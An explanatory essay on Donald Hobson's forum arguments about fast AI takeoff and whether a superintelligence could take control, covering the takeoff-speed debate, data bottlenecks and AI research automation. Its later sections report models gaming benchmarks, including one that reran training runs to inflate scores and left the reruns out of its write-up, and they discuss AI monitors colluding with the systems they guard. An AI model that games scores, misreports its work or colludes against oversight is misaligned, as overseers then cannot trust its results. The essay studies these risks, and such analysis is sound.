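# Donald Hobson on fast AI takeoff, superintelligence and catastrophe

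## Who Donald Hobson is and what the takeoff debate is about

Donald Hobson is a mathematician who writes about artificial intelligence on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI risk, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend. Much of his writing is about how suddenly AI far more capable than humans could arrive, and whether it could then take control of the world. These questions are part of the takeoff debate. "Takeoff" means the transition from AI that roughly matches a person to AI that far exceeds everyone. People disagree about whether it would take days or decades, and about how much the world would already have changed when it began.

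### Hobson's record

On his LessWrong profile, Hobson lists only a master's degree in mathematics from Cambridge and postgraduate study at Edinburgh. His karma, a score based on readers' votes, was 3,261 in March 2025 and 3,379 that autumn, from roughly fifty posts and 1,200 comments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site about doing good with limited resources, he has 23 comments and 50 karma.

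Between April 2022 and February 2025 Hobson published twenty posts on LessWrong. Their subjects include a generalisation of a theorem of Sierpiński and Mazurkiewicz, whether a voting system is immune to tactical voting, pruning neural networks, OpenAI's plan for alignment, and how useful alignment research by aliens would be. The most popular post, "A Data limited future" (August 2022), forecasts a plateau in AI progress that could end suddenly. It has 52 points, and no other post has more than 27.

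The comments cover an even wider range of subjects, including alcohol, beige offices and the evolution of culture. Hobson likes to take a claim to a small, slightly absurd case. In a 2025 discussion of "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that accepts correction from its operators, he remarked that an empty Python terminal qualifies because it does whatever you tell it to in Python. He thought that answer was missing something but said he found it hard to identify what.

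Most of what Hobson has said about takeoff and catastrophe is in comments like these, written in reply to other people's essays. He quotes a sentence and answers it in a paragraph or two, so the other writer has usually chosen the question and the vocabulary. The obvious places to look don't contain a single essay with his whole argument. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* index page lists well over a hundred posts, none of them his, and he does not appear in LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)*, which collects step-by-step stories of how AI could lead to disaster. Readers therefore have to piece together his position from the replies, and comments written years apart to different opponents may not be fully consistent.

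### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers, or humanity, want. An AI can be one without being the other, since a superintelligence could in principle share our goals and a weak chatbot could fail to. Hobson thinks alignment is probably solvable in theory but unsolved at present, so he worries about superintelligence arriving before anyone has solved it.

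In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within days to months, too quickly for society to adjust. On LessWrong, this is called a "hard takeoff", a term that covers anything from minutes to months, while a "soft" takeoff takes years or decades. Both enthusiasts and critics also call a fast takeoff "foom", which is onomatopoeic.

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Hobson gave a short version of this argument in 2025, in reply to a proposal that companies would sell AI training one task at a time and never build a general intelligence. He answered that if companies will automate any task, that includes building a general AI, and a customer will eventually order one. He qualified this by noting that the proposed training method works by trial and error, and that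 it would be hard to train an AI researcher that way without letting it run arbitrary code.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough for its holder to control the world's future against all opposition. The holder might be a company, a state, or the AI itself.

AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that predicts and plans perfectly with unlimited computing power. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, discards those that contradict its experience so far, and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program with about one in a million, so simple explanations count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the remaining programs. No machine can do this, because there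 are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an answer.

Hobson still cited AIXI when an opponent argued that neither nature nor engineers had ever found general intelligence outside networks of simple connected units. Hobson replied that AIXI exists and would be very smart if we had the compute to run it. That is a fair answer to the claim that no other design is conceivable, but it doesn't show how much compute a real machine would need to approach AIXI's intelligence, and the speed of a takeoff depends a good deal on that amount.

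### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff in a long series of blog posts. They later collected the exchange in a book, which describes the central question as whether generally intelligent AIs will be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. The book also includes guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman, a transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 in-person debate, and a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky.

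Yudkowsky thought that a single project could cross some threshold and pull away from the rest of the world. He repeatedly compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, as John Maxwell (2013) points out in *Why AI may not foom*. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes. The same arithmetic applies to an AI if each round of improvement makes possible another round *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, the rounds shrink, and together they add up to only ten times the first. If *k* is 1.1, the rounds grow, and after fifty of them the latest is about 117 times the size of the first. A small change in *k* around 1 therefore determines whether improvement dies out or explodes, though an observer watching the early rounds might see little difference between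 the two.

Hanson doubted that any one project would get so far ahead. In his view, progress comes from many innovations spread across many firms that trade with and copy each other, so AI would speed up the whole economy and leave no single winner. He expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes his position look less relevant. But his objection still stands without that forecast, because it requires only that improvements spread from one project to others.

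The chain reaction also leaves out how long each round takes. With *k* at 1.1, the rounds double in size about every seven rounds, which is a week if a round takes a day and seven years if it takes a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from the research group Forethought, calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time and treats it as the subject's neglected quantity. Growth can reach infinity at a definite date only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three, and so on, any number of doublings will fit within two years. But experiments and training runs take time, and if they set a minimum generation time, growth never reaches infinity, though it can still be faster than exponential. So a sceptic who shows that AI will not "go to infinity" has shown very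 little about whether people could keep up with it.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

By 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had taken up the case against foom, reviving some of Hanson's arguments and adding his own. He proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff, under which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

The world economy grows at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of just under 19 percent a year (2^(1/4) − 1), and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The four-year doubling must also end before the one-year doubling begins, because any four years that include a doubling year will show a doubling too. The table shows two invented economies that both reach 192 percent growth in year 7, after a long period at 3 percent.

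| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output relative to four years before | Abrupt path: growth | Abrupt path: output relative to four years before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.13 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.16 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.26 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 4 | 24% | 1.52 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 5 | 48% | 2.18 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 6 | 96% | 4.03 | 3% | 1.13 |
| 7 | 192% | 10.50 | 192% | 3.19 |

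The gradual economy completes a four-year doubling during year 5, three or four months before its first one-year doubling starts early in year 6, so it counts as slow. The abrupt economy grows by only 13 percent in the four years before its explosion starts, so it counts as fast. Just before year 7, the gradual economy is 4.4 times its original size and the abrupt one is 1.2 times.

Christiano cares about what the world looks like when superintelligence arrives. He expects the world to be strange already by then, while his opponents imagine it still looking ordinary. His "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with theirs. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model in this gradual tradition by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly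 superhuman within another year.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky objected to the claim, common on Christiano's side, that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He replied that the impact would come sooner than superintelligence but usually later on the calendar, because when superintelligence comes within reach is not fixed and depends on one's theory of how minds scale. He seems to be right, but his objection doesn't affect the definition itself, which specifies only the order of events.

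### What the two sides actually disagree about

Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, argued that the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both expect very rapid progress once AI reaches human level. They differ over how AI gets there, particularly over whether the returns on effort jump at some threshold.

Christiano expects no jump mainly because people can usually build a slightly worse version of a thing slightly earlier. If a crude AI researcher is worth having, somebody will build and use one before a good one exists. Proponents of a fast takeoff respond that a small genetic difference separates humans from chimpanzees, yet only humans have a space programme. Christiano replies that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change could greatly improve their ability at both. AI companies are looking for such improvements,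 so they should have found the easy ones by the time AI gets near human level.

This is a good reply about evolution, but it doesn't settle what general intelligence is made of. Martin quotes a caricature by Rob Bensinger, which Bensinger himself labelled unfair, of two people in the early twentieth century arguing about an atomic bomb without knowing any nuclear physics. One pictures an improved TNT and the other a small sun. Bensinger's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, think AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the breadth of a human mind) will depend on new insights, but Christiano finds their conceptual arguments too murky to be persuasive.

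Economic output may also be a poor way to detect any of this. One reply under Martin's post imagines AI's research ability rising from almost nothing to superhuman in one year. After a few months, the AI reinvents old statistical methods. Later it is better than an intern but worse than a top team, and useful for odd jobs that no human had thought worth automating. Then it matches the top team and rapidly improves itself ("foom"). How much the outside world notices beforehand depends on which other tasks AI learns to do first, and on delays such as the one between a diagnostic system working in a laboratory and every hospital using it. In this scenario, progress is continuous but the takeoff is still fast by Christiano's measure.

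Continuity also doesn't rule out a decisive strategic advantage. In a scenario that Martin quotes, the leading AI companies stop publishing, and one of them keeps a six-month lead while innovation accelerates. At that pace, a six-month lead could be equivalent to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution.

The shape of the curve matters to people trying to make AI safe because some of them hope to have weaker, trusted systems supervise slightly stronger ones, step by step. Martin expects this could work even in a very quick takeoff if the steps are small, but thinks it would probably fail across a large jump, where the supervisor would be far less capable than the system it supervised.

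Hobson leans towards the jump. Asked in effect when there would be enough computing power for transformative AI, Hobson's best guess was that there already had been. He thought the compute and data behind GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, would suffice for a superhuman AI "with the right algorithm". If so, the world has far more hardware than superintelligence needs, and whoever finds the algorithm can use the surplus at once. LessWrong lists this kind of resource overhang among Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a hard takeoff. Christiano could accept that the surplus exists and still ask why the right algorithm would be found all at once, when most algorithms are developed in steps that are each useful to somebody.

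## The 2022 forecast of a plateau that could end suddenly

In the spring of 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, presented Chinchilla, a language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). The results suggested that larger models would need proportionally more text, and good text was running short. That August, in *A Data limited future*, Hobson (2022) described the world he expected if such trends continued. He supposed that deep learning can do anything given enough data, so its progress on a task depends on how hard the data is to get. In that world, language models improve only a little. Self-driving cars arrive after somebody builds a film-set town in a desert and lets a thousand of them crash around it for months. AI makes thirty-second clickbait videos. A robot can learn to make an omelette if it has a large supply of eggs and a team to clean up after its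 early attempts.

AI research is the exception, because humans have made too few breakthroughs for a network to learn from. Hobson considered the obvious workarounds. A model could learn to choose the settings of other networks, but people already understand the good settings fairly well, and the trials would have to be small, so the result would be a slightly better classifier of handwritten digits. An agent that wrote code by trial and error would hardly ever produce a program that ran. A model first trained on a lot of human code would produce existing algorithms with minor adjustments. He imagined that a model asked for a superintelligence "designed by Deepmind in 2042" would return a few lines of Python that quack like a duck. He blamed the training data, where nonsense often follows such requests, and noted that his own post had added another example.

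In this world humans keep one advantage, data efficiency. Hobson thought the resulting equilibrium could plausibly last more than a decade. It would end when somebody deliberately invented a much more data-efficient algorithm, stumbled on one while building a routine product, or got a language model to write the code for a superintelligence.

### What a missing algorithm would release

In Hobson's forecast, a decade-long plateau could end in a fast takeoff because AI is missing a single idea, a way to learn from a handful of examples as people do. An AI that learned this way could take on jobs for which data is scarce, including AI research, so the discovery that made AI broadly competent would also start recursive self-improvement. During the plateau, chips, data centres and money would keep accumulating, since AI would still be profitable wherever data was plentiful.

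Hobson thought AI could become far more capable than current systems. In the comments he wrote that AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, would be "vastly superhuman and terrifying" if it learned only from Wikipedia. The mathematics of AIXI's predictions supports at least the idea that it would need so little data. Suppose, for illustration, that the best program for predicting Wikipedia's text is a million bits long. AIXI gives that program a starting weight of 2^(−1,000,000), so AIXI's blended forecast assigns the real text at least 2^(−1,000,000) times the probability that the program assigns it. The total penalty for not knowing the program in advance is therefore at most one million bits, which is almost nothing per character when spread over the tens of billions of characters in the English Wikipedia. An ideal learner would waste very little of the data, far less than present networks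 do.

His claim that GPT-3's compute and data would be enough, given the right algorithm, was a reply to Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). Hobbhahn had adapted a well-known forecasting method based on estimates of the brain's computation. His median date for having enough compute to train transformative AI was 2036, whereas Hobson thought that date had already passed.

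GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so GPT-3 took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23, operations. The research group Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 1,600 times as many. The table is based on a hypothetical cluster that could complete the Grok 4 training run in 100 days.

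| Training run | Operations | Time on the same cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 100 days |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 4 days |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.15 × 10^23 | 1.5 hours |

No engineer could spread such a short run perfectly over a whole cluster, because training steps have to happen in sequence. But the cluster could train about 1,600 models of GPT-3's size in parallel in those 100 days. If Hobson is right, whoever found the algorithm could therefore train a superhuman AI, test variations on it and train its successors without waiting for new hardware.

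Christiano's doubt that algorithms arrive complete still applies, and Hobson's own example supports it, because it describes a single useful improvement. Hobson said that convolutional networks, which look for the same pattern in every part of an image, are more data-efficient than plain ones.

### Self-play, simulators and uploads

Logan Zoellner, another LessWrong user, strongly doubted that data would be the limit. People learn from far less text than Chinchilla did. (Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million, roughly a five-thousandth of Chinchilla's training text.) Zoellner added that YouTube alone holds more than a hundred times as much data as the available text, and that an AI that plays against itself can generate any amount of it.

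Commenters also discussed whether evolution had already done most of a human's training. One doubted that a genome could store much of it, because humans share so much of their genome with creatures that have no brains. Another answered that evolution must have done something, since nobody can teach a banana arithmetic. Hobson thought that fairly few genes encode the brain, and compared them with the small file of code behind GPT-3. This supports his case for a jump, because someone is more likely to discover a short algorithm all at once than a long one.

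Hobson accepted that self-play had made AI "crazy good at go". Zoellner then asked why the same method would not work for physics, software and fusion reactors, since computers can simulate all of them. Hobson replied that a human engineer uses a simulation to learn something, so she stays where it is accurate and adjusts it where it is not. A network in training is rewarded according to the simulator's score, and the easiest way to get a high score may be a design that breaks the simulator. To prevent this, the simulator would have to be broad, accurate and efficient enough to run millions of blind trials. Judging AI research is no easier, because a collection of special-case tricks can pass any particular benchmark without being intelligent.

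For fundamental physics, Hobson invented a joke theory called "multistring harmonic theory" and granted the AI a magical simulator for it. The simulation produces a knot of something that might be a proton. Nobody can check its mass to find out, because the theory defines mass as the rate at which a particle emits "massules", divided by its "intrauniverse bushiness coefficient". The example illustrates that a simulator can't be used to reward a correct theory until somebody has worked out how the theory's terms correspond to things people can measure.

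Another commenter, tailcalled, suggested that a model that had watched all of YouTube would need very little extra data for basic tasks. Hobson replied, "Sure, probably." That may concede more than he intended. If general training reduces the data needed to learn each new task, AI has "enough" data for more and more tasks, and the plateau gradually disappears.

Vladimir Nesov drew a more hopeful conclusion from the forecast, that uploads could arrive before artificial general intelligence. If AI can imitate anything with enough data, it might learn to imitate a particular person from brain-machine interface recordings. Nesov thought this would be the most straightforward way to gain time for alignment research, though he did not find it plausible in the real world. Hobson agreed that a perfect upload is "trivially aligned" and did not worry much about copying errors, since brain damage and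 drugs don't usually produce evil geniuses. But he thought the technology could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and that turning brain recordings into a person is difficult because there is no obvious score to optimise. He expected something else to come first, perhaps a data-efficient algorithm or self-replicating nanotechnology.

### From the Putnam to the Riemann hypothesis

As a concrete test, Zoellner also asked whether an AI that could get full marks on every paper of the Putnam, a notoriously hard annual competition for undergraduates, would be superhuman at the Yang–Mills mass gap. Solving this problem requires rigorously constructing a kind of quantum theory that physicists already use and proving that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

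Hobson distinguished formal proof from the task of connecting informal statements of problems to their formal versions. Self-play suits formal proof, where a computer checks every step, and he was willing to assume an AI that was "just magic" at it. He thought the connection to informal statements would be hard to learn. Twenty years of Putnam papers at twelve questions each make 240 examples, which is "not big data". He suspected that an AI that could solve Putnam problems could not read a web page about the mass gap and return a publishable paper, but that it would probably succeed if a physicist made the question precise, selected from its answers and polished the result. He wasn't sure that anybody would get the Putnam AI to work.

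The Putnam machine came first, in November 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Like the mass gap, it is one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems. The proof was in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

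Hobson's picture of an expert working beside a prover survives this better than one might expect, since Alpöge guided the approach, though Claude outpaced him towards the end. The Riemann hypothesis is also an easier test than the mass gap in the respect Hobson cared about, because it is a precise statement about one well-defined function, whereas the mass gap first requires somebody to construct the theory. His expectation that AI would return existing ideas with small changes has held up badly. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

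The same release shows why the formal version matters. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Another commenter in 2022, Gurkenglas, had expected an AI that would go beyond guessing the next line of a proof and guess the next conjecture. It would translate published mathematics into checked proofs, then write libraries to remove the repetition, until "canonical solutions to our confusions" emerged. Hobson predicted a million lines of "unenlightening trivialities". The first Riemann proof was even longer than he feared, at 17 million lines. A version of 76,000 lines followed within five days, though it may not be any more enlightening.

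### Whether AI can do AI research

Hobson made a sharper prediction in another comment, about AIs that are piles of crude heuristics. He wrote that GPT-5 would code something that resembled its training data, rather than code an AI to minimise its error in predicting text, and would care more about the variable names than about what the program did. This prediction was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a GPT-5 model carrying out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. Hobson seems to have changed his mind too, since by 2025 he was treating AI research as one more task that companies could train AI to do.

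OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the best measure of how much of the work AI can now do at a leading company. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not explain the whole improvement. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

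These figures don't measure breakthroughs, which Hobson said AI could not learn to make. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) came closer to testing that claim. Epoch AI chose a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and looked for models that had never seen the paper on it. It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, cut them off from the internet, and told them to invent a method that beat a strong baseline. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Sol's method seemed to produce 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15 percent. Sol had also apparently copied older methods.

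The models' conduct fits Hobson's point about simulators. Both repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up did not mention its reruns. A smaller test relates to Hobson's remark about digit classifiers. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the training of a small image classifier, and Fable 5 stood out both for its results and for gaming the rules.

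Still, one failed invention is weak evidence for a barrier that was supposed to last a decade. OpenAI's staff credited humans with the ideas they were asked about in GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the length of task AI completes half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months.

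The plateau did not happen, and Hobson's own rule explains much of why. He had said that AI would master anything it could attempt blindly a million times. Mathematics and programming turned out to fit that description, because a proof checker or a test suite can mark each attempt, and Hobson had underestimated how much of both AI could learn this way.

### Byrnes's new paradigm and Greenblatt's objection

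Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) develops an idea similar to Hobson's missing algorithm in more detail. Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is that the human brain's design fits in a small genome, and that humans invented science and rockets without any change to that design. He argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but gives them no clear way past what humans know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for years, but whatever brought it to human level would then take it further.

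Byrnes guessed that going from the first impressive system of this kind to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research and at most two years, and wouldn't need recursive self-improvement. He also expected training to human level to use a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10^22 operations. That is a sixteenth of GPT-3's total, so his estimate is bolder than Hobson's.

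To the objection that someone would already have found such an algorithm if it existed, Byrnes replied that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, and that the Riemann hypothesis was still unproven despite a million-dollar prize, although its proof might turn out to be elegant. A language model has since found that proof, which is awkward for Byrnes because he had expected such models to remain research aids in the same category as Google or a code editor.

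Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made Christiano's objection in the comments, that a weaker version of the new paradigm would come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on enormous clusters. He expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also wrote that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress, since thirty pages could explain much of how modern language models work, yet the models took years of research to develop.

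Greenblatt's figures can also be used to estimate how much the hardware surplus would improve the AI. He measured skill in standard deviations among human Go players, and placed a skilled human 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman player 7.5 above. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, gained perhaps 2 to 4 for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose that Hobson's algorithm reached the skilled level with GPT-3's compute. Using 1,600 times as much compute, or 3.2 tenfold increases, would add at least 6.4 standard deviations at AlphaZero's rate, more than the 5.5 needed to become strongly superhuman. But Greenblatt expected a gain of about 1.2 per tenfold increase in practice around the level of top humans. If that rate held throughout, the surplus would add only 3.8, and the AI would stay well below the strongly superhuman level until somebody improved the algorithm or built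 more chips.

### Data shortages as a brake

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees with much of Hobson's diagnosis. AI still needs far more data than a person does to learn a new skill. The shortage of good text has already reduced the gains from larger training runs, and little data demonstrates research judgement, so automating AI research could take a long time. Forethought disagrees with Hobson about whether AI must become data-efficient before it can help find a data-efficient algorithm. It thinks that many fast copies of an AI with vast knowledge could match human researchers while still needing far more data to learn, and could then search for the algorithm themselves.

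They would face what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind current language models, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, but none of these would exist for a technique that AI invented last week. Epoch's experiment shows a small version of this problem, because models that had memorised the human method, or were given the paper, still fell short of its published results.

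Forethought expects such obstacles to slow an intelligence explosion by less than a factor of two. If each doubling in the earlier two-year example took 50% longer, the first three would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the whole process would take three years but would still accelerate. In that case, data efficiency would come from AI research that was already speeding up, after plenty of visible change, rather than suddenly after a quiet decade.

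Forethought does take seriously the possibility that limited compute could prevent the acceleration. Some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs. If much past progress came from such advances, research on a fixed stock of chips could yield too little for each round of improvement to come faster than the last. This dependence on scale would also count against Hobson's belief that GPT-3's compute was enough, since a better algorithm might need a much larger run before it showed its advantage.

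## The dispute over whether greater intelligence brings power

A superintelligence that arrived overnight would still have to turn its intelligence into control over people with armies, money and AI systems of their own. In November 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that it probably couldn't. They accepted that AI would surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and, for the sake of argument, that somebody might build an AI that pursued its own plans for years. But they doubted that such an AI would beat humans who had AI tools too.

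Hobson wrote five comments that quote and answer the essay, and a sixth in reply to another reader. Neither Boaz Barak nor Ben Edelman replied to him, though both argued at length with other critics.

### Strategy in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. An engineer can check a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company has to follow a ten-year strategy to find out whether it works. They expect AI to be most useful for short-term work, and humans to have plenty of AI that does it. An AI with ambitions of its own would therefore have to be better than human leaders at long-term strategy.

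Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence helps much with strategy, because the world is hard to predict. The most computationally intensive weather models are useful for forecasts of days to weeks, but further ahead they do little better than simple averages. If markets and wars are similar, a brilliant strategist has little advantage over a competent one when planning far ahead. They imagine two firms with AI engineers, one run by a human and the other by an AI, and expect the AI chief executive to have a small advantage at most.

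Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that this reasoning suits systems that stay within fixed bounds, whereas wealth and technology can keep accumulating. Barak replied that simple rules capture the predictable part of such trends and the rest is noise. Another reader thought that an AI unable to see far ahead could gather resources, which help with almost any goal, and act once it had enough. Edelman answered that ambitious humans with AI tools could do the same, and that whatever restrains them could also restrain an AI, provided it wasn't much more capable, which is the point in dispute.

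Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* agrees with Barak and Edelman, because elections and battles may be too complex for anyone to understand perfectly. But an AI would only need to predict them better than its opponents. As one of the essay's readers pointed out, an army that could forecast the weather a day further ahead than its enemy might gain a large advantage. Hobson did not address the essay's central argument about unpredictability, but criticised the evidence around it.

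### Are leaders unusually clever?

Some of that evidence comes from tests the Swedish army gave recruits. The table shows how far above average men in several occupations scored, and what they earned.

| Occupation | Test score above average (standard deviations) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
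| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman say that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. They add that nobody can measure leadership talent the way they can measure chess talent, and that it doesn't transfer well, since Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but not at NeXT.

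Hobson replied that leadership is of course harder to measure, because it happens over longer periods and nobody can give two leaders the same starting conditions. He thought this led to an "inadequate equilibrium", a bad arrangement that persists because nobody can fix it alone. He also wrote that "lying your backside off to voters and shareholders" is an intellectual skill of sorts, and that building hype and getting away with financial misconduct also happen in the brain.

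The measurement point is fair, but it leaves both sides without good evidence. The other point is a valid objection to treating test scores as a measure of everything a mind can do. But it also stretches "intelligence" to cover any mental ability that wins power, which makes the claim that intelligence brings power nearly true by definition. Hobson would still have to show that a superintelligence would have those abilities.

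Another reader had a better answer to the Swedish figures. If leaders need charisma and luck as well as intelligence, selecting for all three will produce leaders who are only moderately clever, even if more intelligence always helps. Suppose that fitness to run a company has a correlation of 0.25 with intelligence, and that firms choose the fittest 0.1% of people. Those people will average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean in fitness but only 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, in intelligence, which is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. Each further standard deviation of intelligence still adds 0.25 standard deviations of fitness. An AI 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence, and average in everything else, would be 5 standard deviations above the mean in fitness, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches.

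The army's scores are therefore compatible with an AI that would outclass nearly every human executive, but they don't show that the trend continues that far, because nobody has data from outside the human range. Paul Christiano, who had defended slow takeoff against Yudkowsky, also thought the figures showed almost nothing. Edelman conceded to him that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article", but added that AI tools might make up for whatever intelligence a human leader lacked.

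### Tools that don't do what their users want

In a brief reply about tools, Hobson imagined a human and an AI with long-term plans, each with a copy of ChatGPT. The human finds it fickle because it doesn't reliably do what people want. Hobson called this a short-term, non-catastrophic alignment problem that makes the tool much less useful. The AI might not have this problem if the same abilities were part of its own mind.

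This answers the objection, because Barak and Edelman's argument works only if the two sides get roughly equal value from their tools. The reply depends on the AI's abilities being well integrated, and Hobson said only "quite possibly". An AI that had to consult a separate chatbot would find it as unreliable as people do. But people still have the problem he described, as Epoch AI's experiment showed when models inflated scores.

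Christiano worried about collusion, a worse problem than unreliability. If AI surpassed people at short tasks, people would have to rely on some AIs to guard against others, and the guards might join the AIs they were meant to guard against. Barak expected companies to give separate AIs separate jobs, such as writing code and testing it, and to judge each by a simple measure. Christiano compared this to people with no knowledge of software supervising senior engineers who were building Amazon and cared only about looking good that day. He was still fairly optimistic that such checks could work for AIs somewhat beyond human level.

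A human in charge may also become a bottleneck. One reader estimated that Jeff Bezos could read about 1,000 pages of company reports in a day, while an AI running Amazon could take in about 30 million times as much. A human chief executive would have to work from summaries or let the tools make the decisions. Barak and Edelman's own footnote on chess supports this. Teams of humans and chess programs used to beat programs alone, but there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human would add nothing.

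Barak's best counterargument is that people choose leaders partly because they believe those leaders share their interests, so an AI might have to be twice as good to get the same job. Kosoy replied that an AI could pose as a human or work through one, and would find plenty of volunteers if the work brought them money and status.

In his sixth comment, Hobson agreed that collections of narrow AIs are useful but thought that a capable agent, once somebody built one, could still beat them easily. He gave a reason in 2025, writing that the world doesn't come divided into separate tasks, so a robot plumber and a robot electrician trained separately might both be unable to help someone who gets an electric shock from the tap. This is a real weakness of narrow tools, though a human who knows a little about both trades could work out what was wrong and send for the right robot.

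The length of task that AI can handle has also grown. Another reader, Jonathan Uesato, warned that "short-term" AI would offer little protection if this length kept growing. Kinniment and colleagues measured it growing roughly tenfold a year. Their measurements mostly cover software tasks with checkable results, so they don't show whether AI can run a company for ten years, but they make it harder to assume that the growth will stop at a safe level.

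### Persuading dogs, children and voters

Barak and Edelman were also sceptical that a superintelligence could manipulate people at will. They argued that an advantage in intelligence can achieve little, as when someone tries to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy.

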